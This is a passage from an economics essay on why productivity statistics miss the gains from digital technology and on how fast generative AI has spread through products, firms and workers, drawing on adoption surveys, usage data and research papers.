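| 1 | 10 | $9 million | $90,000 | $100,000 |
| 2 | 10 | $9 million | $90,000 | $100,000 |
| 3 | 0 | $12 million | $120,000 | $120,000 |

The last column values the redesign at what the ten employees would otherwise have produced. Measured productivity falls by 10% and then jumps by a third in one year, while true productivity stays level and then rises by a fifth. Measured total factor productivity is also too high in year 3. The redesign cost $2 million. If such an asset has to earn $500,000 a year to cover its cost and wear, only $1.5 million of the $2 million increase is a gain in efficiency, and the other $500,000 is the return on the unrecorded investment.

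The error in an economy's measured growth rate depends on whether this hidden investment is speeding up or slowing down. If a tenth of all staff were always redesigning something, measured output would be too low every year but would grow at about the right rate.

After correcting for investment related to computer hardware and software, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that American total factor productivity was 15.9% higher at the end of 2017 than official figures show. In an earlier version of the paper, they estimated a gap of 11.3% at the end of 2004. Together, the estimates imply that corrected productivity grew about 0.3 percentage points a year faster than official productivity between those dates, or about 4% in total.

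That is small compared with the slowdown, since annual growth in total factor productivity fell by about 1.25 points after 2004. Hidden investment explains less than a quarter of the fall, because most of the gap between official and corrected productivity had opened by 2004, so the official figures understated earlier growth too. If the gap had been constant before 2004, hidden investment could explain about a quarter. The J-curve is a convincing account of what happens inside a firm, but by these estimates it explains only a small part of the slowdown.

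### Delay or modest value

Syverson (2018), in *Why Is Productivity Growth Slow?*, lists four ways to reconcile optimism about technology with weak productivity. The optimism may be mistaken, the statistics may miss the gains, a few companies may capture the gains while others waste effort trying to take them, or the benefits may take more time to appear.

People who think the gains are delayed can point to electricity, whose productivity gains came in more than one wave. On this view, the productivity surge of 1995–2004 was the first wave from computing, and firms are still learning to use what came after it. Recent data give this some support. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues report in *Is Software Eating the World?* (2026) that making and using software accounted for about half of American productivity growth and about half of its acceleration after 2017. Software-producing industries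 make up about 6% of the nonfarm economy but contributed more than 40% of the acceleration in total factor productivity.

Software's effect on the industries that buy it is harder to measure. When a bank or retailer rents servers instead of buying them, national accounts treat the rent as a running cost rather than an investment, and count the servers as the cloud company's capital. Bontadini and colleagues warn that this inflates the software industry's measured profits and hides some of the technology's use in other industries.

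The idea that the gains are merely delayed is also hard to disprove, because its supporters can respond to every weak year by saying the gains will come later. By 2018, smartphones had been on sale for more than a decade, long enough to cover most of the delays that researchers have measured in firms. The gains may depend on new business methods that nobody has devised yet, but this has not been shown.

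The other possibility is that smartphones and cloud services are worth less to production than their popularity suggests. John Fernald, who studied the slowdown with Byrne, regards it as a return to normal after an exceptional decade. Growth in 2005–2015 was 1.5 percentage points below the rate of the surge but only 0.2 points below the rate of 1974–1994, so there is a large shortfall to explain only if the surge is treated as normal.

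*Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) describes how a useful invention can raise growth only temporarily. Electric light made workplaces safer and easier to see in, so output per hour rose as firms installed it. Once every workplace had it, productivity stayed at the higher level, but lighting no longer added to growth. The dynamo raised growth for longer because it prompted further inventions. If smartphones mostly let people do familiar things more conveniently, their effect on growth would be temporary, like that of electric light.

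### Can mismeasurement explain the slowdown?

Many of the services that spread after 2004 are free, and gross domestic product (GDP) values goods and services at their market price. A better map on a phone may replace a paper one that people used to buy, so users gain while measured spending falls. Statisticians can also miss improvements in products people do pay for. They added video recorders and mobile phones to the American consumer price index about a decade after the products appeared, by which time their prices had fallen by about 80%.

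But errors of this kind existed before 2004, so they can explain a slowdown only if they became much larger. Syverson calculates that if productivity had kept growing at its 1995–2004 rate, American GDP in 2015 would have been $2.7 trillion higher, or about $8,400 per person. He then tests in four ways whether digital products could account for that gap.

If the statistics were missing growth from digital products, measured productivity should have slowed more in countries that make or use more of them. Productivity also slowed in more than two dozen other rich economies, but the size of the slowdown was unrelated to how important digital technology was in each. Syverson then compared the missing output with existing estimates of what the internet was worth to users beyond what they paid. The largest estimate, which put a generous value on time spent online, was about a third of the missing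 output.

He also calculated that if the industries that make and service digital technology had produced the missing output, their output per worker would have had to rise by 363% in eleven years. His last test compared national income with measured output. Income should be higher if companies pay people to make products that they then give away. American income did exceed output after 2004, by an average of 0.4% of GDP a year, but the gap had opened in 1998, in the middle of the productivity boom, and came from high profits rather than wages.

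Byrne and colleagues corrected the statistics directly. Their adjustments raise labour productivity growth after 2004 but raise it more in 1995–2004, when the United States made more of its own computers and communications equipment. The slowdown therefore becomes slightly larger. Corrections for better internet access and online shopping add only about 0.05 percentage points a year more to the later period than to the earlier one.

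Some economists count most of the benefit from search engines and social networks as outside GDP, because people produce it with their own free time, as they do when they watch television or play football with their children. This is a reasonable way to measure production, but it means that productivity figures can't show whether free services have made people's lives better.

### What people would accept to give up free services

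In a study published in 2019, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers tried to measure that benefit by asking Americans to choose between keeping a service and giving it up for a year in return for a stated sum. The sum varied from person to person, and the median value is the sum that half of them would accept. In 2017 the median was $17,530 a year for search engines, $8,414 for email, $3,648 for digital maps, $1,173 for video streaming and $322 for social media.

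These numbers don't necessarily contradict Syverson's earlier test, even though search engines alone seem to be worth twice the missing $8,400 per person. The $8,400 is how much unmeasured benefits would have had to grow between 2004 and 2015. Most American adults already had email and search in 2004, so only new services and improvements to old ones count towards that growth.

The largest values are also hard to take literally. The choices about whole categories of service were hypothetical, and the value for search engines was 19% higher in 2017 than in 2016, although search had hardly changed. The median values for the study's eight categories add up to about $32,000, roughly the median American's yearly income. People can ask for more money to give up a service than they could pay to keep it, particularly when they imagine losing search while their colleagues and competitors still have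 it.

For Facebook, the researchers carried out the choice for one in every 200 participants so that it had real consequences. The median person wanted about $48 to give up Facebook for a month in 2016 and $38 in 2017. In related work, Brynjolfsson and other colleagues estimated that including this benefit would have added 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to a broader measure of growth. That is a lot for a single free product, but small compared with the slowdown of about 1.5 points.

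Even choices with real money at stake may overstate the value of a social network. Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Americans to deactivate Facebook for four weeks in 2018. Participants reported slightly higher well-being and afterwards valued Facebook less than before. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found in 2023 that students wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks while others stayed on it, but would have paid $28 for everyone at their university, including themselves, to leave. Much of the value they placed on staying came from not being left out, which is no gain to the group as a whole.

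This objection applies less to search and maps, because they are useful even if nobody else has them. Free software has very probably brought people large benefits that GDP omits, but the evidence suggests that those benefits cannot fill most of the gap in productivity growth.

### Industries that the web overturned

Some drastic changes don't show up in the national figures. The table uses American data from the Census Bureau, the trade associations of the newspaper and recording industries, and official employment surveys.

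| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Online share of retail sales | 0.6% (end of 1999) | about 16% (2024) |
| Newspaper classified advertising | $19.6 billion (2000) | $6.2 billion (2009) |
| Recorded music revenue | $14.6 billion (1999) | about $7 billion (2014) |
| Travel agents employed | about 124,000 (2000) | fewer than 75,000 (2014) |

Classified advertisements were easy to move online because they consist only of information, and a website lets people search thousands at once. Craigslist, which offered most of its listings free, began in San Francisco in 1995. Yet in 2005 newspapers' classified revenue was only 12% below its peak. It then fell by almost two-thirds in four years. The recession made the fall steeper, since employers hired less and people bought fewer houses and cars, but the advertisements did not return to newspapers when the economy recovered.

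Recorded music lost customers sooner. The file-sharing program Napster appeared in June 1999 and let people copy songs without paying, long before record companies offered a convenient legal service. Paid streaming later revived the industry, and revenue reached $17.7 billion in 2024, which is more than in 1999 before adjusting for inflation but about a third less after. Listeners also gained access to far more music than any of them had owned on disc, so the fall in revenue is a poor measure of how the value of recorded music changed.

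Travel agents declined partly because of the web and partly because airlines cut their commissions. In 1995, a year before the booking sites Travelocity and Expedia opened, airlines began to cap agents' commissions. Delta stopped paying its standard commission in 2002, when travel was still weak after the attacks of September 2001. Online booking made it easier for airlines to do without agents, so the two causes reinforced each other.

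Shopping moved online much more slowly, because retailers have to store and deliver goods as well as list them. The online share was about 4.5% in 2010 and 11% in 2019. It jumped to about 16% in the second quarter of 2020, when the pandemic closed many shops, then fell as shops reopened and many purchases returned to them. The yearly share didn't reach 16% until about 2024.

Most of these industries are too small to affect national productivity much. At its peak, classified advertising had revenue equal to about 0.2% of GDP, recorded music had even less, and travel agents held less than 0.1% of American jobs. If an industry with sales equal to 0.2% of GDP doubles its efficiency in ten years, it adds about 0.014 percentage points to the economy's annual growth, which is too little to notice in growth rates published to one decimal place.

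Some of the change also moved income from one group to another. Robert Seamans and Feng Zhu estimated that Craigslist saved buyers of classified ads $5 billion between 2000 and 2007. This was a disaster for newspapers, but employers, landlords and people selling cars kept the money.

Retailing is much larger, at around 6% of GDP, but it moved online gradually. From 2004 to 2024, about 0.7% of retail sales moved online each year. If selling online took 30% less labour and capital than selling in a shop, which is a generous assumption, this shift would have raised retail productivity by about 0.2% a year and national productivity by little more than 0.01% a year.

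A technology shows up clearly in national economic figures only if it improves many industries at once, or a few very large ones quickly. Cheap computers improved many at once in the late 1990s, when manufacturers, wholesalers and retailers all reorganised within a few years of each other. The web destroyed much of the newspaper business, but a factory or hospital could use it every day and still do most of its work as before.

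## How a new capability reaches people who already use AI

New AI capabilities today come closest to arriving all at once when a company adds a better model to a product people already use. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT had about 500 million users in April 2025, and none of them needed a new device or account to receive the next model. If a capability can spread as fast as a popular app, one released this way should.

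Before a finished model reaches users, its developer tests it for dangerous abilities and decides who may have it. The developer then needs enough servers to run it and a rule for choosing a model when the user doesn't. Even after people have the new model, they may keep asking the same questions as before.

### Decisions to hold a model back

In April 2026 Anthropic kept its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, off general sale, citing a leap in hacking ability. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, a programme to help them secure their software. Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. AI Impacts counted only jumps of more than ten years in its study of past technologies,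 so seven months is tiny by that measure, but it was enough to change who could use the model.

On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Most people therefore waited about two months for this class of model. Even then, safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, according to the company's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026).

Three days after that launch, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Customers got them back on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the episode and reports that OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order in June had called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access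 to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but the Lawfare article calls the result a licensing system in practice.

People can lose access to a model on a company's servers overnight, whereas a copy of Netscape Navigator on someone's own computer kept working whatever happened to Netscape.

These limits lasted weeks or months, whereas established firms took years to adopt cloud services. By the end of October, the cheapest GPT-5.6 model was becoming the default for free ChatGPT users. Reviews of this length matter a good deal when forecasting a model's first few months but very little when forecasting its first ten years, unless a government refuses permission altogether.

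### Computing power for every answer

A company can copy a model's files almost for free, but it has to run the model again for every answer. Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token takes roughly two arithmetic operations for every parameter, or adjustable number, that the model uses to process it. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) takes as its example Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model that uses 32 billion parameters per token. To read a request of 8,000 tokens and write a reply of 1,000, it needs about

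2 × 32 billion × 9,000 ≈ 576 trillion

operations, plus the work of relating each token to the ones before it.

A reasoning model needs more computation because it writes out intermediate steps before it answers. If the steps take 10,000 tokens and the answer takes 1,000, the model writes 11,000 tokens instead of 1,000. The user also waits longer, because the model normally has to write them one at a time.

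OpenAI had trouble keeping up with demand when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. A day later, 9to5Mac (2025) found the new model in ChatGPT's iPhone app but not yet on the Mac or the web. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the release was taking longer than planned and that traffic from other companies' programs had about doubled in 24 hours. Two days after that, as Dataconomy reported, he told users to expect capacity trade-offs between ChatGPT and outside developers, existing users and new ones, and research and products.

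Epoch AI estimated how much text a model like Kimi K2.6 could produce if it ran on all the Nvidia Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025, roughly 40% of the total supply of AI computing power. It could write about 20 billion tokens a second with requests of 8,000 tokens, but only about 500 million with requests of 128,000 tokens, a length that coding sessions easily reach.

For a model of fixed size, this capacity was growing about 3.4-fold a year, while rough indicators of demand were growing about tenfold. If both rates continued, and capacity started at S times demand, the surplus would last

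ln S / ln(10/3.4) years.

That is 1.5 years for a fivefold surplus and 2.8 years for a twentyfold one. Epoch AI concluded that a shortage was probably near, especially for long tasks.

The demand side of this forecast is the weaker one. One of its indicators is based on all of the roughly 14 million software engineers who use AI every day using it as heavily as staff at Meta do, or as some Apple engineers are allowed to. This assumes the spread of heavy use that a forecaster is trying to predict.

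Estimates of supply also depend on what is counted. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li measured the capacity to run AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks for users. That capacity rose 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity rose 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing power did about 1.8 times as much of this work. At that rate the fivefold surplus would last about two years rather than 1.5.

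Companies ration scarce capacity through prices and usage limits. Anthropic, for example, has cut its customers' quotas at peak hours. But the price of any given level of performance is also falling, faster than for any other transformative technology in history, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Small, cheap models can do what the best models could do a year or so earlier. A chip shortage therefore mainly restricts the newest and largest models, where a new capability would probably appear first.

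### Which model answers

OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* lists the arrangements for chat on each plan at the end of October 2026. The list shows how finely a company can divide access.

| Plan | Everyday model | Strongest option in chat |
|---|---|---|
| Free and Go | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Luna with extra thinking |
| Plus | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Sol with extended thinking |
| Pro | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
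| Business and Enterprise | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI released the first GPT-6 model in early September. Almost two months later, it was still rolling out GPT-6 to paying users in chat, and free users had no version of it there. Subscribers whose menu was set to the latest model moved to GPT-6 automatically, while those who had picked GPT-5.6 Sol by name stayed with it. Employers could decide which models their staff could use. On the $200 Pro plan, users who ran out of their weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro, the Astra option, dropped to an older model.

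A company can also change the default model for all its users. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reported that in May 2026 OpenAI began making GPT-5.5 Instant the default for all ChatGPT users and let paying users keep the previous model for three months. Most people didn't need to do anything to get the new model, as with a default browser.

### Reasoning models before and after GPT-5

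OpenAI gave paying users its first reasoning model in September 2024 and let free users turn one on with a button in January 2025. These models did much better on hard problems in mathematics and programming, but hardly anyone chose them.

GPT-5 largely removed the need to choose between models. It came with a router, a program that selects which questions go to a reasoning model. On 10 August 2025, three days after the launch, Altman reported that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7% (quoted in Willison, 2025). Among subscribers to Plus, the $20-a-month plan, it had risen from 7% to 24%.

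The share of all users who used a reasoning model on a given day depends on how many of them paid, which Epoch AI estimates at about 5% in April 2025. If every paying user behaved like a Plus subscriber, that share was between 0.35% and 1.3% before GPT-5 and about 8% afterwards.

The router probably caused most of the rise among free users, since it made the choice for them. The figures for Plus are harder to interpret because OpenAI was also doubling subscribers' usage limits and making it easier to ask for more thinking by hand, according to posts by Altman that Willison collected. The new figures also cover very few normal days, since the router was not working for part of launch day, and many people were trying the model out of curiosity. Altman did not define "users". If he meant everyone who had used ChatGPT that month, some of the rest had not opened it that day.

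Automatic switching lasted four months for most people. On 11 December 2025 OpenAI ended it for free users and subscribers to Go, its cheapest paid plan, and made the fast GPT-5.2 Instant their default. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* attributes the change to cost. The Decoder attributes it to impatience, since a reasoning model can take several minutes and OpenAI had already added a button that cuts the thinking short. The two explanations are compatible, because the extra tokens cost the company money and make the user wait. Changing a default can reduce the use of a capability as quickly as it can increase it.

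### Developers and business users

Developers who pay to use models in their own programs switch to a new model much faster than people who have to find it in a menu. Their programs send requests to the model through an application programming interface (API). Epoch AI looked at traffic to Anthropic's models on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models. Nearly all paid tokens moved to the newest Anthropic model within two months of its release.

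Replacing a model this way can be as simple as changing its name in a line of code. The developer has already connected the program, set up payment and found customers, and doesn't have to do so again for the new model. Careful firms still test the replacement before they rely on it, which may explain part of the two months.

For comparison, iPhone owners took about five weeks to install iOS 18 on half of the eligible phones and about five months to reach 70%. Both cases are upgrades to something people already had, and adoption rises fastest at the beginning, without the slow start of a logistic curve. Willing users switch first, and the rise slows as only reluctant or inattentive users remain.

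The iPhone figures count phones, whereas the Anthropic figures count tokens and so give more weight to heavy users. Suppose one customer sends 91 requests a day and nine others send one each. If only the large customer switches models, 91% of the traffic moves but only 10% of the customers have switched. OpenRouter also serves mainly developers and carries only about 1% of the world's AI traffic.

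Google's customers were slower to switch to newer models. Gemini 2.0 Flash's share of Gemini traffic fell from 100% to under half within about a month of the release of the first Gemini 2.5 models, but it was still the most used Gemini model in mid-2025. It was cheap, fast and good enough for many tasks.

OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) covers companies that pay for ChatGPT, so it includes office staff as well as programmers. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) gives the main figures. Weekly requests to OpenAI's most advanced reasoning models rose 3.5-fold per active user between 20 April and 22 November 2026, a period with three major releases (GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6). Requests of all kinds rose 1.4-fold, so the share that went to the advanced models grew about 2.5-fold. Some of this growth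 may again be due to the software, because ChatGPT Business has a setting that adds thinking automatically.

Departments tended to increase their use more where GPT-5.6 had improved more on GDPval, a test of professional tasks. The correlation across 19 kinds of department was 0.34, which accounts for about 12% of the variation between them. With so few departments, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.69, so there may be no relationship at all, and better test scores are so far a poor guide to which workers will use a new model.

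### Deployment and diffusion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can give hundreds of millions of people access to a new capability almost at once, but diffusion also depends on how many of them use it, for how long and for what. Their main example is the tiny share of ChatGPT users who used reasoning models in the first year.

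In one survey, most American doctors said they used AI, but that included dictating notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Both figures date from before reasoning models were common, so they are a poor guide to what doctors do now. But they show that adoption can be high even when the most important work has changed little.

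Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from invention to impact into four stages. Developers improve models, then turn them into products. Users learn to work with the products, and finally organisations and laws adapt. They point out that in the 1990s people had years to get used to the internet while computers became cheaper and connections faster. New AI features are deployed instantly, so people have to decide whether to use each one as soon as they hear of it. Narayanan and Kapoor think this has made diffusion only slightly faster, though it feels dramatically faster.

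The distinction is sound, and the first year of reasoning models is good evidence for it. But the subsequent rise in use complicates the conclusion that diffusion must be slow. Use among free users rose at least sevenfold within days, without those users learning anything or changing their habits. Much of the obstacle had been the menu for choosing a model, which OpenAI could remove by itself. This is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because they count the router as product development and call GPT-5 a success on those terms. However, a forecaster needs to know which obstacles a developer can remove quickly and which depend on its customers.

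People who already use AI benefit at once when it gives better answers to the same questions, like a household with wiring that buys an electric lamp. An agent that can take over a day's work is more like a factory motor, because people have to change how they work to benefit from it. They have to decide which work to hand over, give the agent access to the right files and check the result.

*The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, reports that the number of active users of Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and other office work, grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth among people outside software development. The share of individual users who gave it at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold. More than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week,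 and about a quarter used saved instructions for complicated jobs, so a minority had begun to organise their work around the tool.

Inside OpenAI, almost everyone used Codex, and it had largely replaced ChatGPT for work. Use elsewhere was lower and more uneven. Outside customers could use Codex too, so access alone cannot explain the difference. OpenAI's staff know the tool unusually well and work for the company that supplies the computing power, so their use shows what is possible under very favourable conditions, not what a typical firm will do next year. Their use was still growing very quickly in the autumn. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, doubled roughly every month.

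The growth extended beyond technical staff. In June 2026, the median employee in a legal role at OpenAI generated 13 times as many tokens with Codex and ChatGPT as in November 2025, and the median researcher generated more than 50 times as many. Tokens measure how much text the models wrote, including drafts and intermediate steps, so the increase among legal staff does not necessarily mean they completed 13 times as much work.

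## How much AI is used and what it has changed in the economy

Most workplaces use AI less heavily than OpenAI does. Generative AI produces text, images, audio or video in response to prompts. By the spring of 2026, 62% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used it, but only about 6% of the country's working hours involved using it. AI's effect on output depends more on how many hours people work with it, and on what they do with the time they save, than on how many people use it.

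### Comparing AI with the PC and the internet

The best-known evidence on the speed of adoption comes from the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) uses it to compare AI with earlier technologies. About 5,000 people from a panel of paid volunteers answered in August 2024, and the economists weighted the answers to match the Census Bureau's monthly labour survey. In 1984, the Bureau had used that labour survey to ask workers, "Do you use a computer for your job?" The economists asked the same question about generative AI, and a similar one about use outside work.

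"The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI" measures the spread of each technology from its first mass-market product. The starting points are the IBM PC in August 1981 for the personal computer (PC) and ChatGPT in November 2022 for generative AI. For the internet, the starting point is April 1995, when the US National Science Foundation retired its own network and opened the internet to commercial traffic. After two years, 39.5% of people used generative AI, compared with 20% for the internet after two years and 20% for the PC after three. AI's lead was much smaller at work, where 28% of workers used it in 2024 and 25% used computers in 1984.

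Deming told the Harvard Gazette, in *Generative AI embraced faster than internet, PCs*, that AI probably spread quickly because people already had computers and internet connections.

The comparison with the internet depends on the source. The 20% figure comes from the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, but Pew's surveys found 36% of American adults online in 1997. Later data show AI's lead more clearly. In 2000, five years after the starting date, Pew found 52% of adults online but only 14% of those aged 65 or over, which implies about 60% of younger adults. Generative AI passed 60% in three and a half years, and it started from almost nothing, whereas one adult in seven was already online in 1995.

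Since 2024, AI adoption at work has also been ahead of the PC's pace. About 37% of American workers used a computer in 1989 and 47% in 1993, twelve years after the IBM PC came out. Generative AI reached 45% of workers in three and a half years. The table uses three series that the economists publish through the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis: *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* and *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*.

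| Quarter | Adults who use it | Workers who use it for their job | Working hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 44.6% | 33.3% | – |
| Q4 2024 | 46.3% | 31.0% | 1.4% |
| Q1 2025 | 48.0% | 32.7% | 1.6% |
| Q2 2025 | 51.9% | 35.1% | 1.8% |
| Q3 2025 | 54.5% | 37.4% | 1.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 55.9% | 40.7% | 2.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 57.9% | 43.4% | 2.2% |
| Q2 2026 | 61.8% | 45.2% | 2.2% |

Overall adoption has risen by about ten percentage points a year, with no sign yet of levelling off.

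Estimates of AI use differ between surveys. Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026) reports a Gallup poll of 23,717 employees in February 2026, in which half used AI at work but only 13% did so daily. Digital Applied (2026) cites a Pew figure of 21% of workers. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that one recent survey found a fall in use at work, while Gallup's and the Real-Time Population Survey found increases. Someone who asked a chatbot to reword one email last month might count as a user in one survey but not in another.

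### Why the estimate for 2024 rose from 40% to 45%

The table starts at 44.6%, although the economists first reported 39.4% for the same survey. They raised the estimate after finding a fault in their questions. In the 2024 surveys, only people who said they had heard of generative AI were asked about using it.

In August 2025, Bick and colleagues randomly divided survey respondents into two groups. They asked the first group the old sequence of questions, which began with whether respondents had heard of generative AI. They asked the second group directly about use, and those who said no could then give never having heard of it as a reason. In their online appendix, they report that 79.6% of the first group had heard of generative AI, compared with 88.4% of the second. Among people who had heard of it, about the same share used it in both groups, so asking about awareness first had hidden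 some users. The economists suspect that some people denied having heard of AI because they guessed it would shorten the survey.

The correction can be checked against the awareness figures, which were 88.4% with the better questions and 79.6% with the old ones. The ratio is about 1.11, and 1.11 times 40% is about 44%. Awareness under the old questions had barely changed since August 2024, so the economists corrected that year's surveys too. The 45% figure first appeared in the 27 October 2025 version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*. Comparing the old 39% with the latest 62% overstates growth by about five points.

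The corrected questions are also closer to the 1984 questions, which asked about computers directly. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, as published in 2026, concludes that AI spread faster than the PC both at work and overall. The first version had found that the two spread at similar rates at work.

An online panel still includes only people who are already online and fairly comfortable with computers. Rethink Priorities' *Estimating the usage and utility of LLMs in the US general public* separately found that 47% of American adults had used a language model by November 2024. That figure is only a rough check on the panel's result, because it counts anyone who had ever tried one and includes people over 64.

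### ChatGPT's first 100 million users

A chart widely shared in 2023 showed ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in two months, while Instagram, Netflix and other services took years. In *How popular is ChatGPT?*, Korzekwa (2023) traced the 100 million figure to data from Similarweb. He thought ChatGPT's growth was unusual but not a record, since Pokémon Go had grown faster.

Narayanan and Kapoor call the chart perhaps the most misleading piece of evidence for rapid adoption. In AI as Normal Technology, they object that Instagram, Facebook and Twitter depend on network effects and so start slowly, whereas a chatbot is useful to its first user. Spotify was invitation-only at first, and Netflix began with a small catalogue and charged a subscription. They also argue that the chart counts people who tried ChatGPT because it was widely discussed, and that two months is too short for anyone to have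 changed how they work.

These are good reasons not to use the chart to measure diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that growth then slowed sharply, with ChatGPT apparently going only from 100 million to 200 million users in the following year. Growth did stall for a while, and Similarweb recorded a fall of almost 10% in visits in June 2023. But the 100 million of early 2023 was an estimate of monthly users, while OpenAI's later announcements count weekly users, which leaves out anyone who visits less often.

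| Date | Weekly ChatGPT users |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 million |
| August 2024 | 200 million |
| December 2024 | 300 million |
| February 2025 | 400 million |
| April 2025 | 500 million |
| August 2025 | 700 million |
| October 2025 | 800 million |
| June 2026 | 900 million |

OpenAI reports that ChatGPT's weekly users doubled in the nine months to August 2024, then grew 3.5-fold over the next twelve. Neither ChatGPT's slowdown in 2023 nor the fall in Threads' users after its first week predicted the growth that followed. ChatGPT's growth has been slower since October 2025, but OpenAI publishes round numbers when it chooses to, so the true figure for June may have been higher. Digital Applied notes that nobody outside the company has audited its figure of 900 million weekly users.

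ChatGPT's longer record is much better evidence of fast adoption than its first two months. Instagram took nearly eight years to reach a billion monthly users, while ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users after three and a half years. ChatGPT had the advantage that about six billion people were online, though only about 15% of them now use it in a given week.

### Why surveys of firms disagree

For two years, the main American survey of businesses seemed to contradict surveys of workers. In early 2025, the Census Bureau found that about 7% of firms used AI, while about a third of workers said they used it. The 2024 version of the Bick paper suggested that employees were using AI at firms that had not officially adopted it.

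The same economists and two colleagues later found a simpler explanation, which was that the Census Bureau had asked only whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services". Among EU firms that use AI, only about 21% use it for production, while 35% use it for marketing and sales, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). When the Census Bureau began asking about "any of its business functions" instead in November 2025, the measured share of firms using AI immediately rose from about 10% to 17%.

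The new question removes only part of the gap. If firms followed the European pattern, 7% using AI for production would imply about 34% using it for any purpose. European surveys also show firms a list of eight technologies, which may remind managers of uses they would otherwise forget.

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) estimates that about 18% of firms and 41% of workers were using AI at the end of 2025. Large firms are more likely to use AI, so surveys that weight firms by size report higher adoption than surveys that count each firm once.

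### Widespread but shallow use

Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked about use in much more detail in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* In four surveys between August 2025 and May 2026, they showed each worker a list of the ten most important tasks in their occupation, taken from a government database. Workers marked the tasks they regularly did, then the ones they used AI for.

The paper calls current use "widespread but shallow". Workers use AI in many occupations and for many tasks, but in most of them fewer than half of the people doing the work use it. "Shallow" here describes the share of workers who use AI, not the hours each user spends on it.

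If AI's abilities were the only limit on its use, people doing the same task should mostly make the same choice about whether to use it. The economists compared actual use with four published scores of how much AI ought to affect each occupation. Each score accounted for between 5% and 53% of the variation in use. Clerical workers used AI less than the scores predicted, perhaps because of privacy rules or limited technical skills. People with a lot of freedom in how they do their jobs used it more than predicted.

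The ten most common tasks account for 46% to 61% of use in AI companies' records of chatbot conversations, but only 22% in the survey. Part of the difference comes from how researchers sort the conversations. More than 15% of ChatGPT conversations count as editing written material, although only 2.4% of workers have an occupation that lists editing as a task. Software that sorts conversations without information about the user's job may classify a lawyer's request for help with a contract as an editor's work.

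The share of workers who use AI varies more between occupations than the time users spend on it. *Generative AI in the Labor Market* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2025) reports that 63% of workers in computing and mathematics used AI in 2025, compared with 19% in personal services such as cleaning and food preparation. But users in every group spent about 9% to 18% of their working hours using it.

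Executives report lighter use and very little effect. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. An average of 69% of firms across the four countries used AI. More than two-thirds of the executives used it themselves, but the average was only 1.5 hours a week, less than 4% of a 40-hour week. More than 90% said AI had not affected employment at their firm over the previous three years, and 89% said it had not affected sales per employee.

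The last answer is weak evidence against a small gain. Sales per employee can change by several per cent in a year for other reasons, so an executive would probably not notice if AI had added one or two per cent. The answers do make a large effect at the typical firm unlikely. The period also began before most firms had access to good AI tools.

The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years and cut employment by 0.7%. American executives expected a productivity gain of 2.25%. American employees, who answered the same questions, expected AI to increase employment at their firms by 0.5%. A 1.4% gain over three years would add less than half a percentage point a year to productivity growth, far below the acceleration of 1995–2004.

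### From hours to productivity

The survey of workers allows a more direct estimate of AI's effect. Suppose workers use AI for a share h of their hours, and that each of those hours produces a fraction g more than it otherwise would. Total output is then

(1 − h) + h(1 + g) = 1 + hg

times what it would have been without AI. The productivity gain is the share of hours assisted multiplied by the gain in each of those hours.

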